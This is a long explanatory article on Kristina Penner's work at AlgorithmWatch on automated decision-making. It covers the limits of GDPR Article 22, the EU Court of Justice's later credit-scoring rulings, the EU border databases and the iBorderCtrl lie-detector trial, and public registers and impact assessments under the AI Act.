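# Kristina Penner and AlgorithmWatch on automated decision-making and migration

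## Penner's background and the first survey of automated decisions in the EU, 2018 to 2019

Kristina Penner is a peace and conflict researcher by training who became known for her work at AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decision-making (ADM). ADM covers software that makes decisions about people, such as whether they get a visa, a loan or a place on a training course, and software that helps officials make them. Penner wrote the European Union chapter of *Automating Society* (2019), AlgorithmWatch's first survey of ADM systems in Europe. In it, she argued that the EU's main legal safeguard against automated decisions would hardly ever apply, and criticised the EU's plans to automate its borders.

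According to the biography in AlgorithmWatch's *About Us* (2019), Penner took a master's degree in peace and conflict research at Goethe University Frankfurt, and her analysis of EU border management builds on earlier research and counselling on European and German asylum law. She had also worked on media projects and on involving local communities in peace processes in the Philippines.

Penner was executive advisor at AlgorithmWatch when the survey appeared in January 2019. re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society, listed her under the same title on its 2019 speaker's page, *Kristina Penner*. That April she contributed to AlgorithmWatch's *Atlas der Automatisierung* (2019), a study of automated decisions in Germany. By spring 2020 a new colleague, Jessica Wulf, was executive advisor, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Meet our colleagues* (2020). Penner later returned from parental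 leave as operations manager, in charge of staff and organisational development. AlgorithmWatch announced her return in *More Algorithms, more Watchers*, which is undated but mentions the proposed AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission put forward in April 2021.

Penner's present role is uncertain. The staff list in AlgorithmWatch's *Media resources* did not include her in March 2026. It names Kristina Hübner as deputy director, and Hübner's career record in The Org's *Kristina Hübner*, an online staff directory entry, is similar to Penner's. Neither page mentions Penner, so Hübner's posts cannot be attributed to Penner.

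### AlgorithmWatch and its choice of term

Lorena Jaume-Palasí, Lorenz Matzat, Matthias Spielkamp and Katharina Anna Zweig founded AlgorithmWatch as an initiative, and the organisation dates its founding to 2017. Private foundations and individual donors fund its research and the campaigns based on that research. AlgorithmWatch now has offices in Berlin and Zurich, and Spielkamp is still executive director.

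Spielkamp signed the introduction to the 2019 survey with the journalist Brigitte Alfter and Ralph Müller-Eiselt of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, so its definition of ADM is theirs, although Penner's chapter uses the same idea. They did not want to write about "artificial intelligence" because, they argued, the term covers too many disputed ideas and the word "intelligence" suggests a human-like will that machines do not have. The term also leaves out simpler systems. For example, hardly anyone would call a table of points that ranks benefit claimants by risk of fraud AI, since it involves no machine learning, but it can still determine whom the authorities investigate.

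They defined ADM as a procedure in which someone hands over a decision, partly or completely, to another person or organisation, which then uses an automatically executed decision model to act. This is slightly inconsistent, because they add that people delegate only the execution, not the decision itself. An ADM *system* includes the decision model, the code that carries it out, the data, and the political and economic setting in which an authority or company uses it.

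The last element of the definition matters in practice because it means a perfectly accurate system can still be a bad one. An engineer assessing SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, might ask whether its data were accurate and whether its model was biased. The three also wanted to know why the government had adopted such a system at all, for example whether austerity had left too few case workers or whether ministers wanted to push poor people into low-paid jobs.

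The words "partly or completely" are just as important, because they include software that only makes recommendations. EU data protection law sets a different threshold, and most of Penner's legal argument concerns this difference.

### What contributors could find out in five days

The survey covered the EU level and 12 countries that were then member states: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. For each, a contributor asked how society was discussing ADM, what regulation people were proposing, who was responsible for oversight, and which systems were already in use. The editors wanted European examples because American ones, such as software that predicts reoffending, had dominated the debate.

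Each contributor had about five days. They did no investigative research, filed no freedom of information requests, and could not press companies or authorities that refused to answer. In doubtful cases the editors preferred to include an example. AlgorithmWatch disclosed these limits and called the survey explorative. Its findings are good evidence that certain systems existed or that governments were planning them. They provide little evidence of how common such systems were or how well they worked, and a country may have had few entries because its administration was secretive.

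Penner and Spielkamp presented the results at re:publica on 7 May 2019, under a title that placed "citizen scoring" in the EU as well as in China. The summary in AlgorithmWatch's *#rp19 talk* (2019) claimed that governments used these systems much more widely than people knew, without oversight or accountability, which is a firmer claim than the method comfortably supports. The examples were specific, such as a program in the Swedish municipality of Trelleborg that sorted applications for social benefits, checked eligibility against the tax agency's database and issued the decision automatically.

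Penner's chapter is mostly a guide to institutions and laws, from the declaration on AI cooperation that 25 European countries signed in April 2018 to the rules on high-frequency trading. It ends with the systems in use at the EU's borders. Its most consequential legal passage, barely two pages long, covers Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to apply in May 2018.

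### Article 22, condition by condition

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Penner identified three conditions, all of which a case must meet:

1. The decision-making is fully automated.
2. It relies on personal data.
3. The decision has legal consequences for the person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The third condition is the easiest to satisfy. Penner cited guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities that give examples such as the denial of social benefits, the cancellation of a contract and eligibility for credit. Trelleborg's program, as AlgorithmWatch described it, appears to meet all three conditions.

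Even then, Article 22 does not always forbid the decision. The legal scholar Francesca Palmiotto explains in *When Is a Decision Automated?* (2024) that an automated decision is lawful if a contract requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Whoever takes the decision must then offer safeguards, such as a chance to obtain human intervention and to contest the outcome. The second exception matters most for public authorities, since a legislature can authorise their automated decisions. Police work falls under a separate directive with a similar rule.

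Penner objected mainly to the first condition, because in many real systems a person is involved but may follow the computer's recommendation without question. On a literal reading, one official's click takes the whole procedure outside Article 22. She also noted that experts disagreed about what counted as a "decision".

The British visa system is an example of how this works. From 2015 to 2020 the Home Office used a "streaming" tool that sorted visa applicants into three levels of risk, with nationality as one factor. Officials then examined the applications, giving more scrutiny to those with higher risk ratings. If two people applied with equally good papers, the tool might rate one of them as high risk because of her nationality. That rating would use her personal data, and a refusal would affect her, but an official would sign the refusal. When the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants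 and the law firm Foxglove challenged the tool over discrimination and secrecy, the Home Office made the same point, saying that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It gave up the tool in August 2020, before any court had heard the case. Palmiotto notes that the full details of the algorithm remain unknown.

The second condition also leaves out harm to groups and to society. Penner wrote that data protection law, which gives rights to individuals, offered little against these risks. Its transparency rules did not let outsiders examine systems closely enough to protect non-discrimination or pluralism. The survey's unsigned recommendations give the example of software that predicts crime by neighbourhood. It may use no personal data, in which case the GDPR does not apply. Police patrols in the neighbourhood gradually increase, but no resident can point to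 a decision about them individually.

Penner concluded that there was a "high probability" that the GDPR's rules on ADM would apply only "in the rarest of cases". Systems that prepared human decisions could continue to operate. She suggested looking to other laws, such as employment equality law, which might protect platform workers managed by algorithms, or financial regulation, which already required high-frequency traders to keep records of their algorithms for at least five years.

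The passage leans heavily on an earlier Bertelsmann Stiftung study and a 2017 article by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, who denied that the GDPR contained a right to have automated decisions explained. Penner's contribution was to apply that scholarship to a survey of real systems. The passage shows signs of haste. She twice refers to Article 20 as a provision on automated decisions, as it was in the Commission's 2012 draft, but in the final law Article 20 concerns moving one's data between services.

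Penner's argument is also weaker because she omits a relevant part of the guidelines she cites. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 through token human involvement. The human must have the authority and competence to change the result. On this reading, Article 22 still applies when an official approves whatever the screen shows. The law of 2018 therefore offered more protection against rubber-stamping than her chapter suggests, although rubber-stamping is hard to prove because an applicant can rarely see how an official used a score.

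### What the Court of Justice changed

The EU Court of Justice addressed the question in case C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to banks. After a bank turned down a loan applicant with a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy. It also said that the bank made the decision and that SCHUFA only provided information, which is essentially what the Home Office had said about its visa tool.

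The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because Article 22 would not apply to the agency, which did not grant loans, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

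The judgment largely contradicts Penner's forecast of "the rarest of cases", because it covers credit scoring, which is done on a mass scale, even though a human may approve or refuse the loan. It also interprets "decision" broadly, which answers a question Penner had reported as open. Her forecast was a reasonable reading of an unsettled text, but it turned out wrong for scores of this kind.

The result is less clear for public authorities. If an EU country used the visa tool today and officials refused nearly everyone it rated high-risk, a lawyer could argue from the SCHUFA judgment that the rating was the decision. That argument would fail if officials really did examine each file afresh. It could also fail because the British tool determined how closely officials looked at an application, and a court might not regard a closer look as a "similarly significant" effect. The applicant would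 need figures on how often officials departed from the rating, and the authority holds those figures. Even if she won on every point, the state could still rely on a law that authorises the system, provided that law contains proper safeguards.

Palmiotto finished her article weeks before the judgment, so she could not assess how far the ruling reaches. In most of the real migration and asylum cases she considers, software assists officials rather than replacing them, and she concludes that the legal categories fail to capture this. Penner's concern therefore holds up best in migration and asylum, the field she knew from her earlier work.

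The Court's next major ruling on the subject, C-203/22 of 27 February 2025, concerned explanations. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to learn, in intelligible form, which of her personal data the check had used and how they had led to the result. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Penner had reported serious doubts about whether people had any effective right to an explanation. They now have one, but only if the decision counts as automated.

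Neither judgment helps groups much. In an interview with the website RESET, around 2020, Penner gave the example of an Austrian system that predicted job seekers' chances of finding work and so influenced the help they received. The model scored women lower for being women. Caring for children lowered a woman's score further but left a man's unchanged. Penner conceded that the system was fairly transparent, because the authorities had published its weightings, and thought such a score might be defensible if officials used it to compensate for disadvantage. Under the 2025 ruling, a woman with a low score could find out that her sex had counted against her, but not how many other women had lost a training course in the same way.

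## Penner's critique of automated EU borders, and what became of the systems

Penner ended her chapter in AlgorithmWatch's 2019 survey by discussing the EU's external borders. She covered iBorderCtrl, a research project that tried to detect lies from people's faces, and the large databases that authorities use to check travellers. She gave iBorderCtrl more space, but the databases have turned out to matter more, because border guards now use the newest of them on tens of millions of travellers.

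### How the databases fit together

For a long time, how closely the EU examined travellers before they arrived depended mostly on their nationality. Some had to apply for a visa, while others, such as Japanese and Brazilian nationals, could travel without one. Citing a Commission document, Penner described a gradual move from this "country-centric" approach to a "person-centric" one, in which authorities collect data on every non-EU visitor and assess the individual as well as the nationality.

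eu-LISA, an EU agency based in Tallinn, runs the databases. When Penner wrote, it managed three: one for visa applications (VIS), one for asylum seekers' fingerprints (Eurodac), and one for alerts about wanted people, entry bans and stolen documents (SIS II). Three more were on the way. ECRIS-TCN would show which EU countries had convicted a non-EU national of a crime. The Entry/Exit System (EES) would replace passport stamps with a digital record of each short-stay visitor's entries and exits, along with a facial image and fingerprints, so that a computer could work out who had stayed too long. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) would screen visitors who need no visa before they set off. Penner pointed out that police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, would also have access to the EES.

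Interoperability means linking these databases so officials can search them together. The EU adopted the two regulations on it in May 2019, four months after the survey appeared. They provide for a search portal that sends one query to every database the official may consult, a service that compares fingerprints and faces across databases, and a shared store of identity data. A fourth component searches for people recorded under more than one identity. If a woman applied for a visa under her maiden name and now travels under her married name, the software will find the same fingerprints under two names, and an official must decide whether there is an innocent explanation.

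Most of the criticism in this part of the chapter comes from people Penner cites. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, called interoperability a political choice more than a technical one, and saw a "clear trend to mix distinct EU law and policy objectives". Marie-Christine Vergiat, a French member of the European Parliament, argued that a "presumption of irregularity" was replacing the presumption of innocence.

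Michael O'Flaherty, then director of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, asked what happens when an official learns that a database contains something about a person, such as an entry in the criminal records system, but cannot read it. The "hit" alone might influence the official's decision. He also warned that linked databases make discriminatory profiling more likely, because they bring together data that can reveal ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation.

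Penner reported all this with evident sympathy. She added that the EU was going ahead despite the objections, and asked readers to keep O'Flaherty's warning in mind when reading about iBorderCtrl.

### One traveller's application

ETIAS is the system in which a computer comes closest to judging the traveller. Take an invented applicant, a 23-year-old Albanian waitress who wants to visit her sister in Munich. Under the 2018 regulation that created ETIAS, her application would go through these steps:

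1. She fills in an online form. Besides her passport details, she gives her education, her type of occupation and the country where she will stay first. She also answers questions about serious criminal convictions, stays in conflict zones and past orders to leave a country.
2. Software compares her answers with the EU's databases, Interpol's records and a watchlist of people whom the authorities connect with terrorism or serious crime. It might find, for example, that someone has reported her passport stolen.
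3. The software also applies risk rules, which concern people *like* her. They combine characteristics such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. If figures showed that many young Albanians in casual jobs overstayed, she might match a rule without ever having broken one.
4. If nothing matches, the system issues the authorisation automatically. If something does, staff at Frontex, the EU's border agency, check that the match is correct. If it is, an official in the responsible country, here probably Germany, reviews her case and may ask for documents or an interview. The official may not refuse her automatically because she matched a risk rule.
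5. If Germany refuses her, it must give a reason, and she can appeal there under German law.

Penner described the later steps only in a footnote, which said that officials would assess flagged cases individually within four weeks and that anyone they refused could appeal. She mentioned an "individual risk assessment", but listed only database hits and incriminating answers as triggers for manual review, leaving out the risk rules, the most contentious part of the system. A refusal that began with a statistical resemblance to other people is much harder to understand and contest than one based on a stolen passport, particularly for an applicant in Tirana appealing to a German court. Article 22 of the GDPR may not help the applicant either, because an official signs the refusal.

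Penner returned to ETIAS in the EU chapter she wrote with the journalist Fabio Chiusi for AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*. They quoted Ann-Charlotte Nygård of the Fundamental Rights Agency, who feared that ETIAS might unintentionally discriminate against ethnic groups with high migration rates. Nygård also worried about convictions that Europeans would consider unreasonable, such as those for homosexuality, and wanted experts from several disciplines to audit the algorithms.

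The source of the risk rules is another problem. AlgorithmWatch reported in *Visa-free travelers to the EU will undergo “risk” checks from 2023* that Frontex planned to ask member states which indicators their border guards had used in the past to turn people away. The article has no byline, so its views cannot be attributed to Penner. Niovi Vavoula, a migration law scholar at Queen Mary University in London, suspected that some countries kept no such statistics and would offer guards' anecdotes instead. If guards had been unusually suspicious of Albanians, the rules could then make that suspicion look like evidence.

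Frontex expected the software to select about 5% of applicants for manual review, or 50,000 in every million, though many of them would presumably still get their authorisation after a closer look. There is also a reasonable case for written rules, since border guards already act on hunches about nationality and occupation that nobody can audit. But written rules can be audited only if someone independent sees the rules and the results.

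### iBorderCtrl and its lie detector

iBorderCtrl was a research project with EU funding, which its makers tested in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Before leaving home, a non-EU traveller would upload pictures of a passport, a visa and proof of funds, then answer questions from an animated border guard through a webcam. At the border, the system would check the traveller again and recalculate a risk score before a human guard took over. Penner listed eight components:

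- The Automatic Deception Detection System ran the interview and estimated the probability of deceit from tiny facial movements.
- A document tool looked for signs of forgery and scored how likely the papers were to be genuine.
- A biometrics module checked fingerprints and the pattern of veins in the palm.
- A face matching tool compared the traveller's face with photos and video.
- An interface to outside sources cross-checked the traveller against social media and official databases such as SIS II.
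- A risk assessment tool combined all these results into scores for the border guard.
- An analytics tool studied the collected data afterwards.
- A detector searched vehicles for hidden people.

Several of these do ordinary border work, such as checking documents and searching lorries. Penner criticised the lie detector. She raised the "fundamental question" of whether lie detectors work at all, and she also objected to how this one had been tested, citing details from an article in *Der Spiegel*. Only 32 people had taken part, 22 of them men. Most were white Europeans, and only 10 had an Asian or Arab background. Each answered 13 questions, and the system's average accuracy was 75% per question.

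The objection is sound. The system was meant for non-EU nationals, and ten people are far too few to show whether it works equally well on faces unlike those of most participants.

Penner also wrote that 75% accuracy meant a potential error rate of 25%. That is true of a single answer, but a border guard needs the error rate for a whole interview, which depends on how the software combines the answers. If liars lie throughout and the software's mistakes are independent of each other, calling people liars when most of their answers look deceptive will judge about 98% of people correctly, but calling them liars when *any* answer looks deceptive will wrongly accuse about 98% of truthful people. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because software that misreads a person's face on one question will probably misread it on the next. If it were always right or always wrong about a given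 person, the accuracy per interview would also be 75%.

The following illustration of that extreme case is neither Penner's nor the makers'. In it, 10,000 travellers take the interview and 1% of them lie. If the tool is right 75% of the time for liars and truthful people alike, it flags 75 of the 100 liars and 2,475 of the 9,900 truthful people, so about 97% of the people it flags have told the truth. Even at 98% accuracy, it would flag 198 truthful people and only 98 liars, because liars are so rare.

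Penner reported the makers' written reply that nobody should expect 100% accuracy from such technology, and that the lie detector was only one of many components feeding a single, weighted risk score. They thought it "highly unlikely" that the overall system would amount to pseudoscientific border control, because a human remained in the loop.

This answers part of the objection. A truthful person whom the tool flagged would face a guard's questions, not automatic refusal, and good results on other checks might offset a bad interview. But combining scores only helps if each one carries some information. If facial movements reveal nothing about lying, the lie detector's score should have no weight. Reviewing some 2,500 false alarms per 10,000 travellers would also add to border guards' workload, although one of the project's stated aims was to reduce it.

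Penner was also suspicious of the project's commercial side. The scientists said that EU funding kept economic interests out of it. She contrasted this with the Commission's "success story" about iBorderCtrl, which ended with the statement that the partners were likely to benefit from a European security market worth €128 billion by 2020.

### The end of the trial and the fight over its documents

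The project ended in August 2019. In their 2020 chapter, Penner and Chiusi called its results contradictory. The makers described the system as a prototype, unsuitable for use at a real border without further development, but also thought similar functions could be added to ETIAS. Nobody had publicly evaluated the automated tools. In an introduction he signed alone, Chiusi added that the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis had shown that no real traveller took part in the Greek pilot. The trial therefore provides hardly any evidence of how the system would have treated people with something at stake.

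Outsiders also struggled to find out what the project had done. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician who became a member of the European Parliament in 2019, asked the EU agency that managed the grant for the project's documents, including its ethical and legal assessments. The agency withheld many of them, mainly to protect the partners' commercial interests, and Breyer sued.

In case T-158/19, decided on 15 December 2021, the EU's General Court ruled partly in Breyer's favour. It held that the agency had failed to rule on his request for documents about the project's authorisation, and had withheld some material that the protection of commercial interests did not cover. But it let the agency withhold information about the technology itself. The judges accepted that the public had an interest in debating whether such tools were desirable and deserved public money. They thought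 publishing the project's results could serve that interest. Breyer appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in case C-135/22 P on 7 September 2023.

The distinction between research and use is defensible, since a prototype is not used to refuse anyone entry. But a debate held after the results appear comes too late to influence whether the EU should fund the work. Penner and Chiusi had also found gaps in the published results.

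Other projects continued parts of iBorderCtrl's approach. According to the 2020 chapter, its coordinators were also involved in TRESSPASS, which received almost €8 million from the EU and was due to run until November 2021. TRESSPASS aimed to replace uniform checks with "risk-based" ones that would assess travellers' identity, possessions, capability and intent. Automated lie detection has not become routine at EU borders, despite fears that it would. iBorderCtrl did not become part of the EES or ETIAS, although the AI Act permits such tools as high-risk systems.

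### The databases in 2026

The databases were delayed by years. Penner expected the EES by 2020 and ETIAS in 2021, as officials then planned. In 2020, she and Chiusi gave 2022 as the date for both. According to eu-LISA, the EES went live on 12 October 2025, and countries could introduce it gradually until 9 April 2026.

Officially, it has been in full operation since the next day, but its use is uneven in practice. A 150-day grace period expired on 6 September 2026, as Corry (2026) reported in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time*, and the Commission let nine countries delay full enforcement without setting a new deadline. *EU Lets Nine Schengen Countries Delay Full EES Biometric Checks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) lists France, Germany and Italy among them and cites technical problems and fears of passenger delays.

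ETIAS has not started. In July 2026 the EU postponed it from late 2026 to 2027 (Klurman, 2026, *EU delays ETIAS ‘visa’ system, again*). In August the EU postponed the launch indefinitely, which Corry (2026) attributed to technical failures in the EES in *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*. In mid-October there was still no launch date and travellers could not yet apply, but the authorities had already found more than 150 fraudulent websites aimed at them (Corry, 2026, *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*). No public statement by Penner on these events has been found.

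The authorities argue for the EES over passport stamps, which can be illegible or forged and which a guard has to leaf through to count days. In a statement that EU Reporter published as *Entry/Exit System (EES) is fully operational* (2026), the Commission's migration commissioner argued that digital records help to identify overstayers, prevent irregular movements and combat identity fraud. By April 2026 the system had registered more than 52 million entries and exits and over 27,000 refusals of entry, according to Commission figures in EUbusiness. Officials had identified almost 700 of the people refused as security threats. The Commission also said that registering a traveller took 70 seconds on average when the system worked at full capacity.

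These figures show that the EES operates on a huge scale, but they don't measure how much it achieves. There was roughly one refusal for every 1,900 crossings, and fewer than 3% of the refusals concerned security. Border guards already refused people before the EES existed, for reasons such as lacking a visa or enough money. To judge what the system adds, one would need to know how many overstayers and impostors guards caught only because of it, and how many people it flagged by mistake.

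eu-LISA's first quarterly statistics, for the early months of the roll-out, record 8,180 refusals and 492,345 exemptions from fingerprinting. They cover only crossing points that were already using the system. The exemptions do not in themselves indicate a fault, since the rules excuse young children, among others.

The Data Protection Supervisor's warning, cited in the 2019 chapter, has held up well. The EES combines migration control with policing by design, and the Commission now promotes it on both grounds. Vergiat's "presumption of irregularity" is a political judgement that statistics cannot prove or disprove, though the EES lends it some support by recording every short-stay visitor to find the few who overstay. Technical failures have caused much of the trouble so far, a risk that neither Penner nor the critics she cited emphasised.

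O'Flaherty's warning about discriminatory profiling is harder to assess. The EES regulation requires eu-LISA to publish refusals by nationality and grounds for refusal, so researchers can look for patterns that suggest discrimination as the data become more complete. These totals will not show whether a hit in another database influenced an official's decision. ETIAS has no results to examine yet because its risk rules have not been applied to any real applications.

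## Public registers and impact assessments, from the 2020 report to German administration

AlgorithmWatch and the Bertelsmann Stiftung published their second survey, the *Automating Society Report 2020*, in October 2020. It covered 16 countries, adding Estonia, Greece, Portugal and Switzerland to the original 12. In the introduction, *Life in the automated society*, Chiusi (2020) wrote that the use of ADM systems had "vastly increased" in just over a year, but that governments and companies in all 16 countries still disclosed too little about them.

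The evidence that authorities keep automated systems secret is stronger than the evidence that they are using more of them, because researchers who search again in more countries will find more systems even if authorities have adopted few new ones. Poland went furthest in enforcing secrecy, with up to five years in prison for anyone who discloses the algorithms or risk indicators of STIR, its system for detecting bank accounts used for crime.

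Chiusi found few systems that clearly helped people. One was VioGén, which Spain has used since 2007 to assess risk in domestic violence cases. He called it "far from perfect" but said it had helped protect many women. A Portuguese system had reportedly cut prescription fraud by 80% in a year, and Slovenian tax authorities told researchers that their fraud detection software was useful. Outsiders could hardly check such claims, and Chiusi used this to argue for openness, since secrecy also hides evidence that a system works.

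Penner is credited only on the EU chapter, which was co-written with Chiusi. The policy recommendations have no byline, so the demands for registers and audits are AlgorithmWatch's. No statement has been found from Penner on the 2021 assessment tool or the German law discussed below.

The joint chapter discusses the origins of the AI Act. In February 2020 the Commission proposed binding requirements for "high-risk" AI only, and Penner and Chiusi reported criticism that its definition of risk was circular and vague. They quoted AlgorithmWatch's fear that VioGén would escape regulation. The final Act covers tools police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, so VioGén would escape only if it were too simple to count as AI. Penner and Chiusi also described a European Parliament committee's draft report calling for a compulsory fundamental rights impact assessment before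 police or courts used AI. The AI Act now contains a broader version of that idea.

### What a register can and cannot show

In its 2020 recommendations, AlgorithmWatch asked the EU to require every member state to set up public registers of the ADM systems its authorities use. Each entry would give the system's purpose, explain the logic of its model and name its developer, in plain language and as structured data. In its written evidence to the German parliament, *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung* (Sombetzki, 2026), AlgorithmWatch also asked for entries to include the problem the system is meant to solve, its effects on fundamental rights, its energy use and the people responsible for it.

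Register entries need detail to be useful. If a city lists a program that "supports the processing of housing benefit applications", an applicant learns almost nothing. If the city explains that the program ranks applications by risk of fraud, using rent and household size, and that officials visit the homes of the top 5%, she can ask whether large families get more visits, provided she knows whom to ask.

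Even a good register cannot reveal a system that an authority has failed to enter, or show whether a system played a part in a particular refusal. Its entries also do not show how far officials rely on a score, which often determines whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies.

AlgorithmWatch knew that disclosure was not enough, so it also called for independent audits, access to data for researchers, and national centres of expertise that would advise authorities but have no regulatory powers. Spanish law already required quality controls and source code audits for automated administrative acts, yet public bodies rarely shared details of their systems. France had required algorithmic transparency since 2016, but exceptions shielded Parcoursup, the system that sorts university applicants.

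AlgorithmWatch admitted that the audit proposal was unfinished. It had no satisfactory answer to who should audit a system, when, or what an auditor should do if an authority ignored a bad result.

### The two-stage impact assessment

The following year, AlgorithmWatch offered authorities a more practical aid, a tool for assessing automated systems that came out of a study with the University of Basel for the Swiss canton of Zurich. In *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector*, Loi, Mätzener and colleagues (2021) argued that a system's risks can't be determined from its general category, so authorities should assess each system individually, before and during use.

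In the first stage, officials answer 19 triage questions about harm, fairness and autonomy while they are still planning the system. For example, could hackers profit from breaking in? Can people insist on a different procedure? Can the authority fully reverse or compensate for a wrong decision? Does the system change its own parameters, so that it may treat two identical cases differently?

If the answers raise no significant concern, the authority only has to keep them on file with its reasons. A spell checker would probably pass, since officials use it when writing decisions but it does not affect what they decide. Otherwise the authority must write a transparency report, using a flow chart to determine which of 20 further questions it has to answer. Officials answer some of these before they design the system and most after testing it. They answer the last question, whether anyone has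 challenged the system's results, once it is running.

The dialect recognition software of Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees is a suitable test case for this. The Office has used it since 2017 on asylum seekers who have no valid identity papers. An applicant describes a picture aloud, and the software estimates which language or dialect he is speaking. Officials treat the result as one indication of where he comes from. In the example below, an Arabic speaker says he is Syrian. The answers are illustrative and do not come from the Office or AlgorithmWatch.

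| Triage question | Illustrative answer | What the report must then cover |
|---|---|---|
| Does the decision involve specially protected data? | Yes. His speech may reveal his ethnic origin. | How the Office protects the recordings, and which privacy risks remain |
| Does the system influence what officials decide? | Yes. A result pointing to Egypt may make an official doubt his account. | How the Office tested the software, and how it handles errors |
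| Can he prove a mistake without going to court? | Probably not. | Who answers challenges, and whether he can learn the result |
| Does the system use a statistical model of people? | Yes. It compares his speech with that of other speakers. | How the Office measured bias, and any unfairness it could not remove |
| Do officials lack the competence to criticise the result? | Often. An official who speaks no Arabic cannot judge a dialect. | How the Office explains results to officials and applicants |

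The section on performance might be the most revealing part of the report. Loi and colleagues ask authorities to measure a system against the problem it is meant to solve. The Office wants to know where people come from, but the software only recognises their dialect. If the man grew up in Damascus with Egyptian parents, the software could identify his dialect correctly and still mislead the official. Reporting how accurately it recognises dialects would therefore not be enough. The report would also have to compare the software with the Office's earlier methods, such as asking linguists to analyse recordings.

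The tool cannot stop a bad project. If a report reveals serious faults, the authority is supposed to reconsider its goals or invest more in a solution, but no outsider can force it to. Loi and colleagues illustrate this, perhaps more starkly than they intended, with an imaginary Swiss program that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. The canton's report is complete even though it names "No one" to answer challenges from the people affected and includes no plans to monitor the program.

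Loi and colleagues anticipated the criticism. They wrote that the example is not a model of good practice and that honest reports should make systems "gradually improvable". That is plausible if the report is public, because a defence lawyer or journalist could use the words "No one". They therefore wanted reports in a public register, but allowed exceptions, for instance to protect personal data. In those cases the register would name the bodies that had received the report. An asylum authority would probably ask for such an exception, so asylum applicants might see less than people affected by other systems, even though they have the most at stake.

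### Articles 27 and 49 of the AI Act

The AI Act turned parts of these demands into law. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, and from private companies that provide public services, before they first use a high-risk system. Systems that help to run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, are exempt. Banks and insurers must also carry out an assessment if they use AI to score borrowers or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe:

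1. the process in which it will use the system;
2. how long and how often it will use it;
3. which people and groups the system is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to them;
5. how humans will oversee the system;
6. what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

It then uses a standard questionnaire to send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. It must update the assessment if something important changes.

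Article 49 requires companies that supply high-risk systems to register them in an EU database, and public authorities to register their use of them. An authority's entry contains its contact details, a link to the supplier's entry and a summary of its impact assessment. The supplier's entry describes the system's purpose, the data it uses and its basic logic. Most of the database is public, but authorities working on policing, migration and asylum use a closed section.

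AlgorithmWatch and the many other organisations that had lobbied for similar rules gained a good deal here. The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the impact assessment or the duty of authorities to register their use. Both are now binding law across the EU, whereas the 2021 tool was voluntary.

The Act also leaves large gaps. AlgorithmWatch wanted registers to cover every ADM system in the public sector, but the Act covers only AI in certain listed fields, so a simple points table for spotting benefit fraud may not be covered. The public gets only a summary of the full assessment that goes to the regulator. Article 27 does not require an assessment of whether the new system works better than the old procedure.

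The box-ticking objection applies to Article 27 as much as to the voluntary tool, because in both cases the authority that wants the system writes the assessment. An official under pressure to introduce the system can write "a case worker reviews every result" under "human oversight" without finding out how often case workers disagree with the software. The regulator could ask for those figures, but only if it has enough staff to read the assessments and enough independence to challenge another part of the state, two conditions that became important in Germany.

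### Germany's register and its AI law

In the introduction to the 2020 survey, Chiusi reports that activists opposed a face recognition trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station so loudly that the government did not introduce the system anywhere in Germany. But Chiusi adds that critics of ADM systems there were often accused of rejecting innovation altogether.

The digital ministry now runs a catalogue of the federal government's AI applications, the "Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten" (marketplace of AI possibilities). It is meant to show ministries and agencies what AI can do and what others have learned from using it. Entries are voluntary, and an agency has more reason to list a new chatbot it is proud of than software that looks for fraud.

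Germany's law implementing the AI Act was a chance to replace this catalogue with a compulsory one. Member states had to name their regulators by 2 August 2025, but the German cabinet did not adopt its bill until 11 February 2026, according to *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gleiss Lutz. On 23 March 2026 Pia Sombetzki appeared before the Bundestag's digital committee as AlgorithmWatch's expert witness.

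Sombetzki called for a public register that would be binding on all federal authorities. She thought the EU database would include only a few of the systems in use, with too little information on each. She denied that EU law prevented this, since a register of authorities' activities does not restrict trade between member states, and the Netherlands already had one.

Sombetzki also answered the objection about cost. She argued that an electronic link to the EU database would save officials from entering the same information twice, that the register could replace the voluntary platforms, and that agencies could find software others had already developed instead of paying for it again. The argument makes sense, but she estimated neither the costs nor the savings. Her list of required information would take longer to complete than a short entry, because officials would have to properly analyze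 every system, including harmless ones. A triage like the one in AlgorithmWatch's own tool would reduce that work.

The constitution limited her proposal, because the federal government cannot currently create a joint register with the 16 states and can bind state authorities only where they carry out federal law. The register would have included the asylum office, which is a federal authority, but would have left out many systems in schools, local police forces and city halls.

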